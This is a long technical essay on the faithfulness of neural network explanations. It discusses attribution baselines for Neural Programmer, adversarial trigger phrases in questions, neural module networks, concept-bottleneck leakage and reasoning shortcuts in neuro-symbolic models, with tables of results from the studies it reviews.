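The paper's worked example is "which nation earned the most gold medals". These are the selections for the real question and for the empty one:

| Step | Operator | Operator, empty question | Column | Column, empty question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reset | reset | gold | bronze |
| 2 | previous | previous | gold | bronze |
| 3 | first | argmax | gold | total |
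| 4 | print | print | nation | nation |

Seven of the eight selections get zero. Reset, previous, print and the nation column are the same in both programs, and the gold column has no effect at the first three steps because none of those operators uses a column. That leaves the choice of `first` at step three:

| Input | Credit for choosing `first` |
|---|---|
| Column-match feature (cm) | 1.96 |
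| "gold" | 0.98 |
| Table-match feature (tm) | 0.00 |
| "the" | −0.09 |
| Column-match token | −0.10 |
| "which" | −0.21 |
| "medals" | −0.23 |
| "earned" | −0.28 |
| "nation" | −0.42 |
| "most" | −0.62 |
| Sum | 0.99 |

The match feature contributes 1.96, and the words and the marker token together contribute −0.97, so the credits sum to 0.99. A single credit can exceed 1 because others cancel it, but a probability cannot change by more than 1. If completeness holds, the probability of `first` therefore rose from almost 0 with the empty question to almost 1 with the real one. The paper does not report whether the earlier selections stayed soft during the calculation, which the guarantee of completeness requires.

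The negative credit for "most" makes sense, since a question about a maximum should steer the network away from `first`. But the network already selected `argmax` at this step when the question was empty. With the real question it selected the gold column there too, so keeping `argmax` would have given reset, previous, argmax (gold), print (nation), which does compute a maximum. Instead, the question moved the network from `argmax` to `first`, which works only if the table is sorted.

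A feature meant for choosing columns has the largest influence on the choice of an operator, probably through the history network, which receives the columns selected at earlier steps. At steps one and two, the real question changed the column from bronze to gold. Those selections get zero in the figure, which under this rule means only that they played no part when the program ran. They could still have affected the operator at step three.

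### What zeroing the match feature does

An empty question matches nothing, so the preprocessing step would produce zeros for it. Using zeros therefore makes the baseline consistent, but it splits the credit for a single word. "Gold" affects the network through its word vector, which gets 0.98, and by matching a column name, which contributes to the 1.96. The figure does not show how much of the 1.96 comes from "gold", because "nation" also matches a column name. Replacing "gold" with "silver" changes both the word vector and the match feature, and no single number in the figure describes the combined change.

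If the reference kept the match feature, the credits would measure what the words add once the network has that feature. They would sum to the probability of `first` for the real question minus its probability with the match feature and no words. That sum would be about 0.39 if the feature alone raised the probability to 0.6, and zero if the feature raised it to 0.99. We cannot work out the feature's effect on its own from the published credits, because they come from a path along which the words and the feature increase together. Running the network once more with the feature and no words would measure that effect, although a match never occurs in practice without words to cause it.

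### Default programs

The program that the network selects for an empty question is the table's default program. Some defaults are far more common than others. The paper also lists the column names that the attributions most often linked to each one:

| Default program | Tables | Some of the column names | Kind of table |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset, reset, argmax, print | 109 | date, position, points, competition | sports |
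| reset, previous, argmax, print | 68 | rank, total, bronze, gold, silver | medal tallies |
| reset, reset, first, print | 29 | name, year, nationality, rank | player rankings |
| reset, most frequent entry, first, print | 25 | title, role, genre, event | awards |
| reset, reset, argmin, print | 17 | year, height, floors | buildings |

The default for medal tallies makes sense because medal tables often end with a row of totals, which `argmax` would return as the winner. When every row is selected, `previous` drops the last row by shifting the mask up by one. But the selector receives column names, and information about cells only through their matches with the question, so without a match it cannot detect whether a table has a totals row. Mudrakarta and colleagues point out that the network may answer wrongly when there is no such row.

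On average, 36.9% of the operators selected for real questions matched the table's default. The team takes this as a sign that the network relies heavily on the table, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. The seven most common defaults all start with `reset` and end with `print`. Neelakantan and colleagues found that 69.3% of correct answers came from programs that end in `print`. If the same share held for all questions, agreement at step four alone would account for about 17 of the 36.9 percentage points, whatever the table contained. Comparing each program with the default of an unrelated table would show how much agreement to expect regardless of the table.

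Default programs also expose a weakness of the empty question as a reference. Suppose the probability of `previous` is 0.95 with the empty question and 0.97 with the real one. The credits for the question then add up to 0.02, and the rule for unchanged selections replaces them with zeros. The zeros correctly describe the question's contribution, but they don't explain where `previous`, the strangest operator in the medal program, came from. The rule can also hide real effects of the question. If the probability of `previous` rose from 0.40 to 0.97 and it was the top choice both times, the rule would discard a change of 0.57.

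To find out what the table contributed, the team ran a second analysis that kept the question empty and attributed the default selections to the column names. The table above lists the resulting names. The paper does not specify the reference input for this step. The ranking of names may depend on the input used, since a blank column name is no more obviously neutral than a blank question.

For the image network, the team left out every case in which the empty question gave the same answer as the real one, because attributions are uninformative there. That is reasonable for each individual case, but the remaining examples overstate how much the network uses the question.

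### Right answers from wrong programs

The medal program returned the right nation because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. `first` returns the top row whether or not `previous` has dropped the last one, so the paper's second reason, that the winner was not in the last row, is irrelevant.

Variations on the earlier table of Cuba (5 gold medals), Norway (3) and Kenya (2) show how easily different programs can produce the same answer. All three programs end by printing the nation.

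| Table | reset, argmax (gold) | previous, argmax (gold) | previous, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most medals first, no total row | Cuba | Cuba | Cuba |
| Most medals first, total row | Total | Cuba | Cuba |
| Norway, Cuba, Kenya, total row | Total | Cuba | Norway |
| Fewest medals first, no total row | Cuba | Norway | Kenya |

All three programs are right on the first table, and none is right on all four. A test set of tables like the first cannot distinguish between them, and neither can training on answers.

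To measure the problem, Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the network on perturbed development tables that Pasupat and Liang had created in 2016. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%, a net loss of almost a third of the correct answers. Wrong programs may have produced more than that share of the original correct answers, since a wrong program can also give the right answer on a perturbed table. For example, a program that assumes `select` will match only one row still works if the perturbed table has only one match.

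### Editing the questions

The team also used the attributions to list trigger words for each operator, many of them irrelevant to what the operator does. "Not" was a trigger for `next`, `last` and `argmin`, and "same" for `next` and `most frequent entry`. The team then wrote phrases that contained these irrelevant words but didn't change a question's meaning, and attached them to the start or end of every question. As a control, they did the same with phrases whose words had low attributions.

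| Phrase | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| "if its all the same" | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| "in not many words" | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| "one way or another" | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| "please answer" (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| "do you know" (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

Accuracy falls to 3.3% when the four trigger phrases are combined and to 27.1% when the two control phrases are combined. A question presumably counts as correct in these figures only if the network answers every version correctly. The network then has eight chances to fail with the trigger phrases and only four with the controls, so the single-phrase results are the better comparison. In those results, even the mildest trigger phrase lowers accuracy more than the most damaging control phrase.

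The controls are shorter, however, at two or three words against four to six, so length could explain part of the effect. The image experiment allows a fairer comparison between two four-word phrases. "In not many words", which contains the trigger words, reduced that network's accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%, while "answer this for me" reduced it to 49.8%. Length or unfamiliarity clearly explains some of the drop there, but the trigger words lower accuracy further.

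Removing words had a smaller effect. The team deleted stop words such as "a", "at" and "the" from the questions the network had answered correctly, and accuracy fell to 28.5%. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", for example, "at" had triggered `next`, and deleting it led to a wrong answer. The test left out questions the network had originally got wrong, so accuracy could only fall.

In another test, the team kept only the words that most often received the highest credit and deleted the rest. With just five items kept ("many", "number", "after", "total" and the token that marks a match with the table), the network recovered more than half of its original accuracy. This is less surprising given that the column-match vectors stayed in place, so the network still received information from the deleted words. Also, 46.1% of the correct answers that Neelakantan and colleagues analysed came from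 programs that only count all the rows, or that select matching rows and then count or print them. Such programs require little more than the type of question and the location of the match.

The other two networks had similar weaknesses. The image network kept more than half of its accuracy when "color" was the only word left in any question. When the team replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "tweet", 75.6% of the previously correct answers stayed the same. For the passage network, the team used attributions to predict which attacks would fail. The attacks, from earlier work by Jia and Liang, add a misleading sentence to the passage. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had received high credit in the question, 63% of attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. This is some of the better evidence for the attributions, because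 Jia and Liang created the attacks without using attributions.

### Choosing a reference input

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* originally advised choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. A low score alone is not enough, because an imperceptibly altered picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed against it would partly describe the microscope.

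Some networks meet this standard. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecule classifiers, uses an input of zeros as its baseline and justifies it by checking that all fourteen of its networks predict no pattern is present in that input. Neural Programmer fails the same check because it has no way to abstain. An empty question still produces a complete program, in which the probability of `previous` may be close to 1.

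More recent work disagrees about what a neutral reference is. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that it must lie on the decision boundary, where the network has no preference between classes. They search for such points and choose one for each input, although they tested the method only on synthetic data. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define neutrality by the output, as equal probability for every class. Their method starts from the real input and changes it step by step to bring the prediction closer to that state. Applied to Neural Programmer, the definitions give different totals. Suppose the real question gives `first` a probability of 0.99 and `previous` 0.97, and the empty question gives them 0 and 0.95:

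| Reference | Total credit for `first` | Total credit for `previous` |
|---|---|---|
| Empty question | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the chosen operator near zero | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tie between the chosen operator and one rival | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| All 15 operators equally likely | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The references in the last three rows would make the choice of `previous` visible, but they may not exist if only the question can change. When the column names alone determine the operator, no wording of the question produces a tie, so the user has to alter the table as well or accept the closest point the search can reach. Martino and Tschiatschek allow for this by measuring completeness from the endpoint the search reaches. They tested their method on six image classifiers, where it clearly improved one measure of attribution quality and was only competitive on the others.

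The baseline can also be a real input that leads to a different output. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains tumour detection in tissue slides by taking the baseline from slides without tumours, because a baseline from the same class makes the explanation less discriminating. For Neural Programmer, the baseline could be a real question about the same table for which the network chooses another operator. The credits would then explain why the network chose `first` for one question and `argmax` for the other, which developers often want to know.

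A network's training also affects which inputs it treats as missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the reference for a language model that learned to fill in masked words at every position, so the mask has a learned meaning of "no information here". The paper notes that models trained to predict the next word have no equivalent, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Neural Programmer did not train on empty questions either, but it did train with a tenth of its words randomly replaced by an "unknown word" token, so a question made entirely of that token is a plausible alternative to padding. Such a question would not be perfectly neutral, because the token also stands for every rare word and no training question consisted entirely of it.

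In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four references (zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average word vector) on a single network, which scores how goal-directed a text is. They judged the attributions by removing the words with the highest credits, or keeping only those, and measuring the change in the network's score. Masks did slightly worse than the other three, which performed practically the same. This standard test therefore hardly helped to choose between references. The network's output at the reference differed more clearly between the four and also depended on the length of the text. It was lowest for zeros at nearly all lengths, so the team chose zeros. The poor result for masks need not contradict the previous paper. This network builds on RoBERTa, whose original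 training masks only a fraction of each text, so a text consisting only of masks would be unfamiliar to it.

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) concludes that no rigorous theory identifies the best reference for an arbitrary input. A theory may not be able to do this, because the best reference depends on the question being asked. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes an explicit reference as an advantage for this reason. A weather model, for instance, has no obvious "null" state, and a seasonal average and an earlier forecast would suit different purposes.

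Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, state their question in this way for large language models. They replace only the words they want to explain with an end-of-text token, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and measure how the probability of a fixed response changes. Leaving the table intact serves the same purpose in the Neural Programmer audit. Liang and colleagues add that a credit's sign indicates support or opposition only relative to this reference, a limit that also applies to the negative credit for "most".

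### Matching the attribution to the intervention

The credit an attribution method gives an input is often read as a prediction of what would happen if someone removed that input. The accuracy of this prediction depends on how the input is removed, and Dhawan (2026) measured how much in *FlyHack*, a single-author preprint. The study uses models of a fly's visual system with 604 classes of connection between cell types. Dhawan replaced the signal in each class with its average over other films and recorded the effect on the model's output. Dhawan then compared these effects with two sets of attributions, one that estimates the effect of the same replacement and one that estimates the effect of setting the connection to zero.

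| Agreement with the measured effects | Matching attribution | Attribution for zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all 604 connections | 0.872 | 0.126 |
| Rank correlation, most important connections only | 0.783 | 0.132 |
| Chance that a true top-20 connection outranks another | 0.970 | 0.933 |
| Share of the true top 20 in the attribution's own top 20 | 0.655 | 0.485 |

Attributions made for the wrong intervention still rank most of the important connections near the top, but their finer ordering is almost unrelated to the measured effects. Dhawan concludes that the sizes of attributions are meaningful only for the intervention they were built for. Matching the attribution to the intervention does not guarantee accuracy, since with integrated gradients and another kind of replacement, the matching version reached a correlation of only 0.118 on one of the two behaviours tested.

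These are connections inside a vision model, so the numbers do not apply to words in a question, but the reasoning does. The credits in the "most gold medals" figure describe a change from an empty question with no matches to the full question. Deleting "at" from a complete sentence, or adding "in not many words" to it, is a different change. The figure therefore does not show that deleting "most" raises the probability of `first` by 0.62. Mudrakarta and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using the credits to find suspicious words and then measuring the effect of each edit directly.

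### Choosing a comparison system

The edited questions and tables show what the network depends on, while the comparisons in the original Neural Programmer paper were meant to show how hard the task is. These comparisons are baselines in the other sense of the word, and they differ in how much they change at once:

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence network | the whole design | 8.9%, against 34.1% |
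| Pointer network | the whole design | 4.0%, against 34.1% |
| Neural Programmer without match flags | one input feature | 31.1%, against 34.1% |
| Control phrases | a few harmless words | 27.1%, against 3.3% with trigger phrases |
| Perturbed tables | the table | 23%, against 33.5% |
| Empty question | the question | no published figure |

The two networks without built-in operators were evaluated on easier selections of questions. Neelakantan and colleagues ran the sequence-to-sequence network only on the 1,623 development questions with fewer than 400 input tokens, and the pointer network only on the 1,829 whose answers come from the cells of tables with fewer than 100 rows. Counting the excluded questions as wrong would lower their scores to 5.1% and 2.6% on the full set of 2,831.

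It is less clear why Neural Programmer does so much better. Neelakantan and colleagues take the results to confirm that networks have difficulty learning discrete operations from small datasets. But Neural Programmer also has match flags, a mask over the rows and a loss designed for ambiguous answers. Removing the match flags lowers the score by only 3 points, so they cannot explain much of the gap by themselves. The sequence-to-sequence network also must read the table as one long string, and the pointer network cannot produce a number that is missing from the table. To isolate the effect of the operators, a comparison would replace some of them, such as `argmax` and `count`, with small trained networks and keep everything else the same.

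Dhawan found a similar problem when comparing the fly models with ordinary image networks. At one contrast level, a disturbance had to be 0.231 times the contrast to reverse the direction of motion in the fly models' output, but only 0.126 times for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. Larger ordinary networks reached 0.212, so the comparison at equal size is not enough to show that the fly's wiring makes a network robust. Dhawan does not attribute the remaining difference to the wiring, because the two families also differed in their training schedule and in several other ways.

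Comparing Neural Programmer with any of these rival networks doesn't show whether it uses the question properly, because it could outscore them while often applying `first` to sorted tables. A better comparison is with the same network when the question is removed. The audit reports this figure only for the image network, which kept 44.3% of its 61.1% accuracy when the questions were empty. That is about 27 percentage points, so the question accounts for the other 34.

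The result also suggests that the word "color" contributes less than it first appears. The image network kept just over 50% of its accuracy with that one word, but it would have kept 44.3% with no words. The five-word result for Neural Programmer has no such baseline. It is probably lower than for images, because the most common default programs all print a cell, while many of the network's correct answers are counts. Anyone with the trained network could measure the baseline by running the default programs and scoring their answers.

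Researchers can build a question-blind control in two ways. One is to give a trained network an empty question, which measures how well that network does without it, though the network may do worse than it could because the input is unfamiliar. The other is to train a new network on only the tables and answers, which measures how much of the test can be passed without reading the questions. A high score on the second control is a fault of the dataset and would make every other score on that dataset less meaningful.

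Perturbed tables complement both controls. The question-blind control detects a network that ignores the question, but the medal program would pass it because the word "gold" and the column match did change the operator to `first`. Moving the rows exposes that error. Perturbed tables can also help in training. According to Mudrakarta and colleagues, they raised accuracy by 7% for what was then the best model trained on labelled programs. They suggest the same remedy for Neural Programmer's dependence on row order but did not retrain the network to test it.

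## Tests of whether modules, masks and labels mean what their names say

In Neural Programmer, `count` always counts because a programmer wrote it. In many other systems, training also determines what each step does. A neural module network answers a question by chaining small trained networks, called modules, with names such as "find" and "filter". Each name describes only what the designer intended the module to do.

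The argument for these networks is that people can follow their steps. To determine whether any spheres lie to the left of a small gray block, a module network might run "find", "transform", "filter" and "answer". The first three modules each produce an attention map, a grid of numbers over the image that works as a soft mask. A person can look at these maps and check, for example, whether "find" highlighted the block.

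### A soft layout and a test with human readers

The order in which the modules run is called the layout. Several early module networks used hard selection to choose it and needed expert-written layouts to train well. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) made the layout soft with Stack-NMN, a network that uses soft selection over its modules at every step. A second set of weights selects the words that specify what the modules should find. A memory stack stores attention maps from earlier steps, so a module such as "compare" can use two of them.

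The soft layout made Stack-NMN much less dependent on expert layouts. On CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated images and questions, it answered 96.5% of questions correctly with expert layouts and 93.0% without them. The accuracy of an older network with a hard layout fell from 83.7% to 69.0% without expert layouts.

Hu and colleagues also hardened the layout after training, which left accuracy at 94.8% with expert layouts and 90.0% without them. The 1.7-point drop with expert layouts is surprising because that network put, on average, over 99.99% of its weight on one module. Its average entropy was 0.000075, while a step split evenly between two modules has an entropy of 0.69. At most about one step in 9,000 could have been evenly split, too few to explain the drop. As with logic gates, near-certain selections did not guarantee that the discrete version would perform as well.

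Two tests with human evaluators checked whether the steps helped people, comparing Stack-NMN with MAC, a network that also works in steps but has no named modules. The evaluators saw the top-weighted module, the most important words and the attention map at each step. In one test, they rated how clearly they understood the reasoning, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the other, they predicted, without seeing the network's answer, whether it was right. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

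| Network | Clarity rating | Correct predictions (95% interval) | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, no expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

Evaluators found the modular networks much clearer, but this barely improved their predictions. Their predictions beat guessing by more than the margin of error only for the version without expert layouts, and that version's interval overlaps MAC's. Intervals this wide correspond to about 200 judgements per network, too few to establish a six-point difference.

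The version with the highest clarity rating also had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to imitate the experts' layouts without solving the problem that way. The differences in prediction scores are too small to confirm this, but the results show that a high clarity rating is poor evidence that people understand what a network is doing.

### Checking each module against human annotations

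A more direct test compares each module's output with what a person would expect from its name. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, 2020) call this agreement module-wise faithfulness. They collected the correct intermediate outputs by hand for 536 examples from NLVR2, where a network decides whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and for 215 from DROP, which asks questions about passages of text.

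They supplied the correct program for every example in the test, so a low score could not be the fault of the part that translates sentences into programs. For example, "All the dogs are black" becomes

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

In the image network, an object detector proposes 36 boxes per image. Modules such as "find" and "filter" then give each box a probability of belonging to their output. To score a module, the team kept the boxes with a probability above 0.5 and compared them with boxes drawn by people. Two boxes match if their overlap is more than half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the module's boxes that match a human one, recall is the share of human boxes that the module found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Perfect modules would reach an average F1 of only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable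 box.

Text modules distribute a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. If people marked the spans $s_1, \dots, s_N$ as the correct output, the module's score is

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability on word $j$. Lower is better, but zero is possible only when there is a single span. With three spans, even an ideal module has to divide its probability, and the best possible score is $3 \ln 3 \approx 3.3$. The scores are therefore useful for comparing networks on the same questions, but they have no fixed meaning in themselves.

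The basic image network was right on 71.2% of the sentences, almost the same as the 71.7% of a comparable network without modules. Its faithfulness score was only 0.11. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples, only about 7% of those its modules selected matched a human box. The program was correct, but the intermediate steps mostly did not do what their names described.

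### How "find" takes over the work of "filter"

The phrase "red car" can be written as the program filter[red](find[car]). If "find" returns every car, "filter" has to remove those that are not red. If "find" returns only the red cars, "filter" can pass them on unchanged. The final output is the same in both cases, so a loss based on the answer cannot distinguish between them.

"Find" should not be able to do this, because its only argument is "car". But the network processes the whole sentence before the modules run, and each word's vector carries information about the words around it, so the vector for "car" can include "red". In one of the paper's examples, "find" was supposed to locate llamas and selected none, presumably because the sentence also contained the word "eating" and no llama in the picture was eating.

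The design of the "count" module can make the problem worse. Subramanian and colleagues compared three versions:

- Layer-count multiplies each box's visual features by its probability, adds them up and passes the result through a small neural network. It has access to what is in the boxes, so it can learn to recognise and select objects itself. The modules before it then have little reason to produce meaningful probabilities. In one example, "find" gave most boxes meaningless probabilities and the count was still correct.
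- Sum-count adds up the probabilities and uses nothing else. An incorrect total can only be corrected by changing the probabilities, so training has to improve the earlier modules.
- Graph-count also ignores the visual features, but it has a few hundred parameters with which it learns to discount overlapping boxes and boxes with low probabilities.

Sum-count also has a weakness. If twenty boxes each have a probability of 5%, the module counts one object (20 × 0.05 = 1), even though each box is very unlikely to be selected. As with Neural Programmer's `count`, the sum is the correct average count. But if the boxes were independent, the chance of selecting exactly one would be only 38%, and the chance of selecting none would be 36%. A hard mask that keeps boxes above 0.5 would give a count of zero.

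Overlapping boxes cause a different conflict. If two boxes cover the same dog, giving each a probability of 1 identifies the dog correctly but produces a count of 2. Giving each 0.5 produces the right count, but neither box is above the threshold, so the faithfulness test scores the dog as missed. Training on counts can therefore push Sum-count away from masks that score well on the test, which may be why it had the highest precision of the three versions (0.49) but the lowest recall (0.31).

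### Remedies and their cost

Besides changing "count", the team tried two remedies on the image network. One hides the rest of the sentence from each module, so that the vector for "car" no longer contains information about "red". The other trains "find" and "filter" in advance on a different dataset that labels the correct boxes.

| Image network | Accuracy | Faithfulness, all modules | "find" | "filter" |
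|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph-count, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Graph-count, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Together, the changes raise faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lower accuracy by 2.5 points. Pretraining does not lower accuracy but needs labelled boxes. Adding the two remedies to Graph-count separately improves faithfulness by 0.05 and 0.08, while adding both improves it by 0.19, more than the sum of the separate gains. The best network still reaches only about half of the maximum faithfulness of 0.89.

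Supervising the intermediate steps helped the text network even more clearly. With automatically generated labels for some module outputs, its faithfulness score improved from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better), and its answer F1 rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened the faithfulness score to 8.4. Without a module that picks the longest touchdown, "find" has to select the longest one itself instead of returning every touchdown.

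An unrestricted module can make a network less faithful. In a version trained without labelled programs, Subramanian and colleagues included a module that could predict the answer directly from the text. Removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. The module helped with questions that the others could not express, but whenever the network used it, the others received no training.

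Faithfulness is valuable for explanation, but it does not reliably improve performance on questions that combine steps in new ways. In the one test with text, the team trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. In three similar tests with images, the more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

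### When a concept score carries extra information

Concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to labels. They first predict a list of concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those predictions to compute the answer. A user can read the concepts and correct any that are wrong. In a hard bottleneck, each concept is 0 or 1. In a soft one, it can be any value between 0 and 1, and the extra precision can carry information unrelated to the concept's name, which is called leakage.

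Suppose an alarm should sound if there is smoke or heat, and the four possible cases are equally common. A soft model might learn these scores:

| Smoke | Heat | Should the alarm sound? | Smoke score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | 1 |

The smoke score is always right when rounded to 0 or 1, but whether it is 0.1 or 0.4 depends on whether there is heat. The last part of the model can therefore sound the alarm whenever the smoke score is above 0.25, ignore the heat score completely and still be right in all four cases. If a user then replaces the scores with the true values, the model fails to sound the alarm when there is heat without smoke, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

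Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $c_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat c_i$ its predicted score and $y$ the correct answer. If $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, the concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ is

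$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the alarm example, the true presence of smoke removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer and the smoke score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do. In the example, ICL is 0.41 if the heat score is accurate.

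The team also measured the harm directly by replacing all the predicted concepts with true values and comparing the result with a final layer trained on true values from the start. The last column of the table shows this measurement for three pairs of models that look almost identical by the usual measures. The datasets are synthetic. A logit is a score before it is converted into a probability, so it can take any value.

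| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Loss with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | soft | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| TabularToy | logit | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | logit, strong concept training | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| dSprites | logit, weaker concept training | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | soft, weak concept training | 100% | 100% | 0 |
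| 3dshapes | soft, very weak concept training | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The last model predicts every concept and every answer correctly, but it loses two thirds of its accuracy when it receives the true concepts. Concept accuracy cannot detect this because it rounds the scores first, which removes the information that the model uses.

Across eight sets of experiments, including some on photographs of birds and images of skin lesions, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The measure is therefore a useful warning sign, especially on the synthetic data, but it can't replace the intervention itself. The intervention can also fail to detect leakage, because a model that leaks information can still do well when someone corrects its concepts.

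Leakage increased when encoding extra information in the concepts could help the model do the task. Removing some of the concepts needed for the task increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear final layer for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. If the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, and no concept represents this, the model can learn to encode it in another concept, such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

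Stronger training on the concepts reduced leakage in soft models but did not eliminate it. Hard bottlenecks trained in two separate parts avoid leakage by design, but they are less accurate when the concepts are incomplete. On the bird data, a final layer given an incomplete set of true concepts reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full set.

Other measures of leakage still require judgement. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones, and treats any advantage of the first as leakage. Its example is a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its own measure depended on the type of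 classifier used to estimate it.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage for four designs, each trained once. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108, and the fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002. ECBM scored low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so nothing leaks through the concepts, but they don't explain the answer either.

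### Right answers from wrongly grounded symbols

Leakage depends on the extra precision of soft scores, so rounding can remove it. Rounding does not remove reasoning shortcuts, in which a model gives correct answers while its symbols stand for the wrong things. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases of this in *neuro-symbolic* models. These models combine a network that recognises concepts with fixed logical rules that compute the answer, and they usually learn from answers alone.

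The main example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian, and vice versa, always makes the right decision, but its explanation is wrong. The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the network would report pedestrians in the road as a red light and the ambulance would drive on.

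The rule determines how many shortcuts are possible. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and is trained only on whether their sum is odd or even. It can read each digit as any of the five digits with the same parity, which gives $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, ways to read the ten digits. Reading every digit as one of the opposite parity also works, which brings the total to about 19.5 million. All of these readings give the right answer for every pair, but only one identifies the digits correctly. If the network is trained on the sum itself and the training data include pairs of equal digits, only the correct reading fits, because two fours, for example, must add up to 8.

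More data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. Marconato and colleagues review a proof that if different concepts lead to the same answer, a sufficiently flexible network can learn the wrong ones even from unlimited data. Some of these models compute an exact average over discrete readings by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that fit an answer. They still learn shortcuts, so soft computation is not the cause here.

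*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) measured the result on two digit tasks designed so that the answers don't determine the correct reading. DeepProbLog and semantic loss are established methods. The diffusion method fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. The last column is for new digit combinations or other data outside the training distribution.

| Task | Method | Correct answers | Correct concepts | Correct answers, shifted data |
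|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 5.8% |
| MNIST Half | Semantic loss | 99.6% | 42.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST Half | Diffusion | 99.1% | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| MNIST Even-Odd | DeepProbLog | 70.8% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| MNIST Even-Odd | Semantic loss | 97.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| MNIST Even-Odd | Diffusion | 98.3% | 20.3% | 0.0% |

On Even-Odd, the semantic-loss network gave the right answer 97.4% of the time but recognised almost none of the concepts. Random guessing would get both digits of a pair right 1% of the time, so the network must have learned to misread the digits consistently. Its failure on shifted data confirms that this misreading works only for the training task. These tasks are deliberately extreme, but the pattern also appeared on real driving scenes, where DeepProbLog's F1 score was 63.7 for the permitted actions and 10.4 for the concepts behind them (on a scale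 of 0 to 100).

The diffusion method improves the concepts, but most are still wrong on Even-Odd. Its clearer advantage is that it is less confident when it is wrong. Calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 82.2% with semantic loss to 2.6%, so a user would at least see that the concepts are uncertain.

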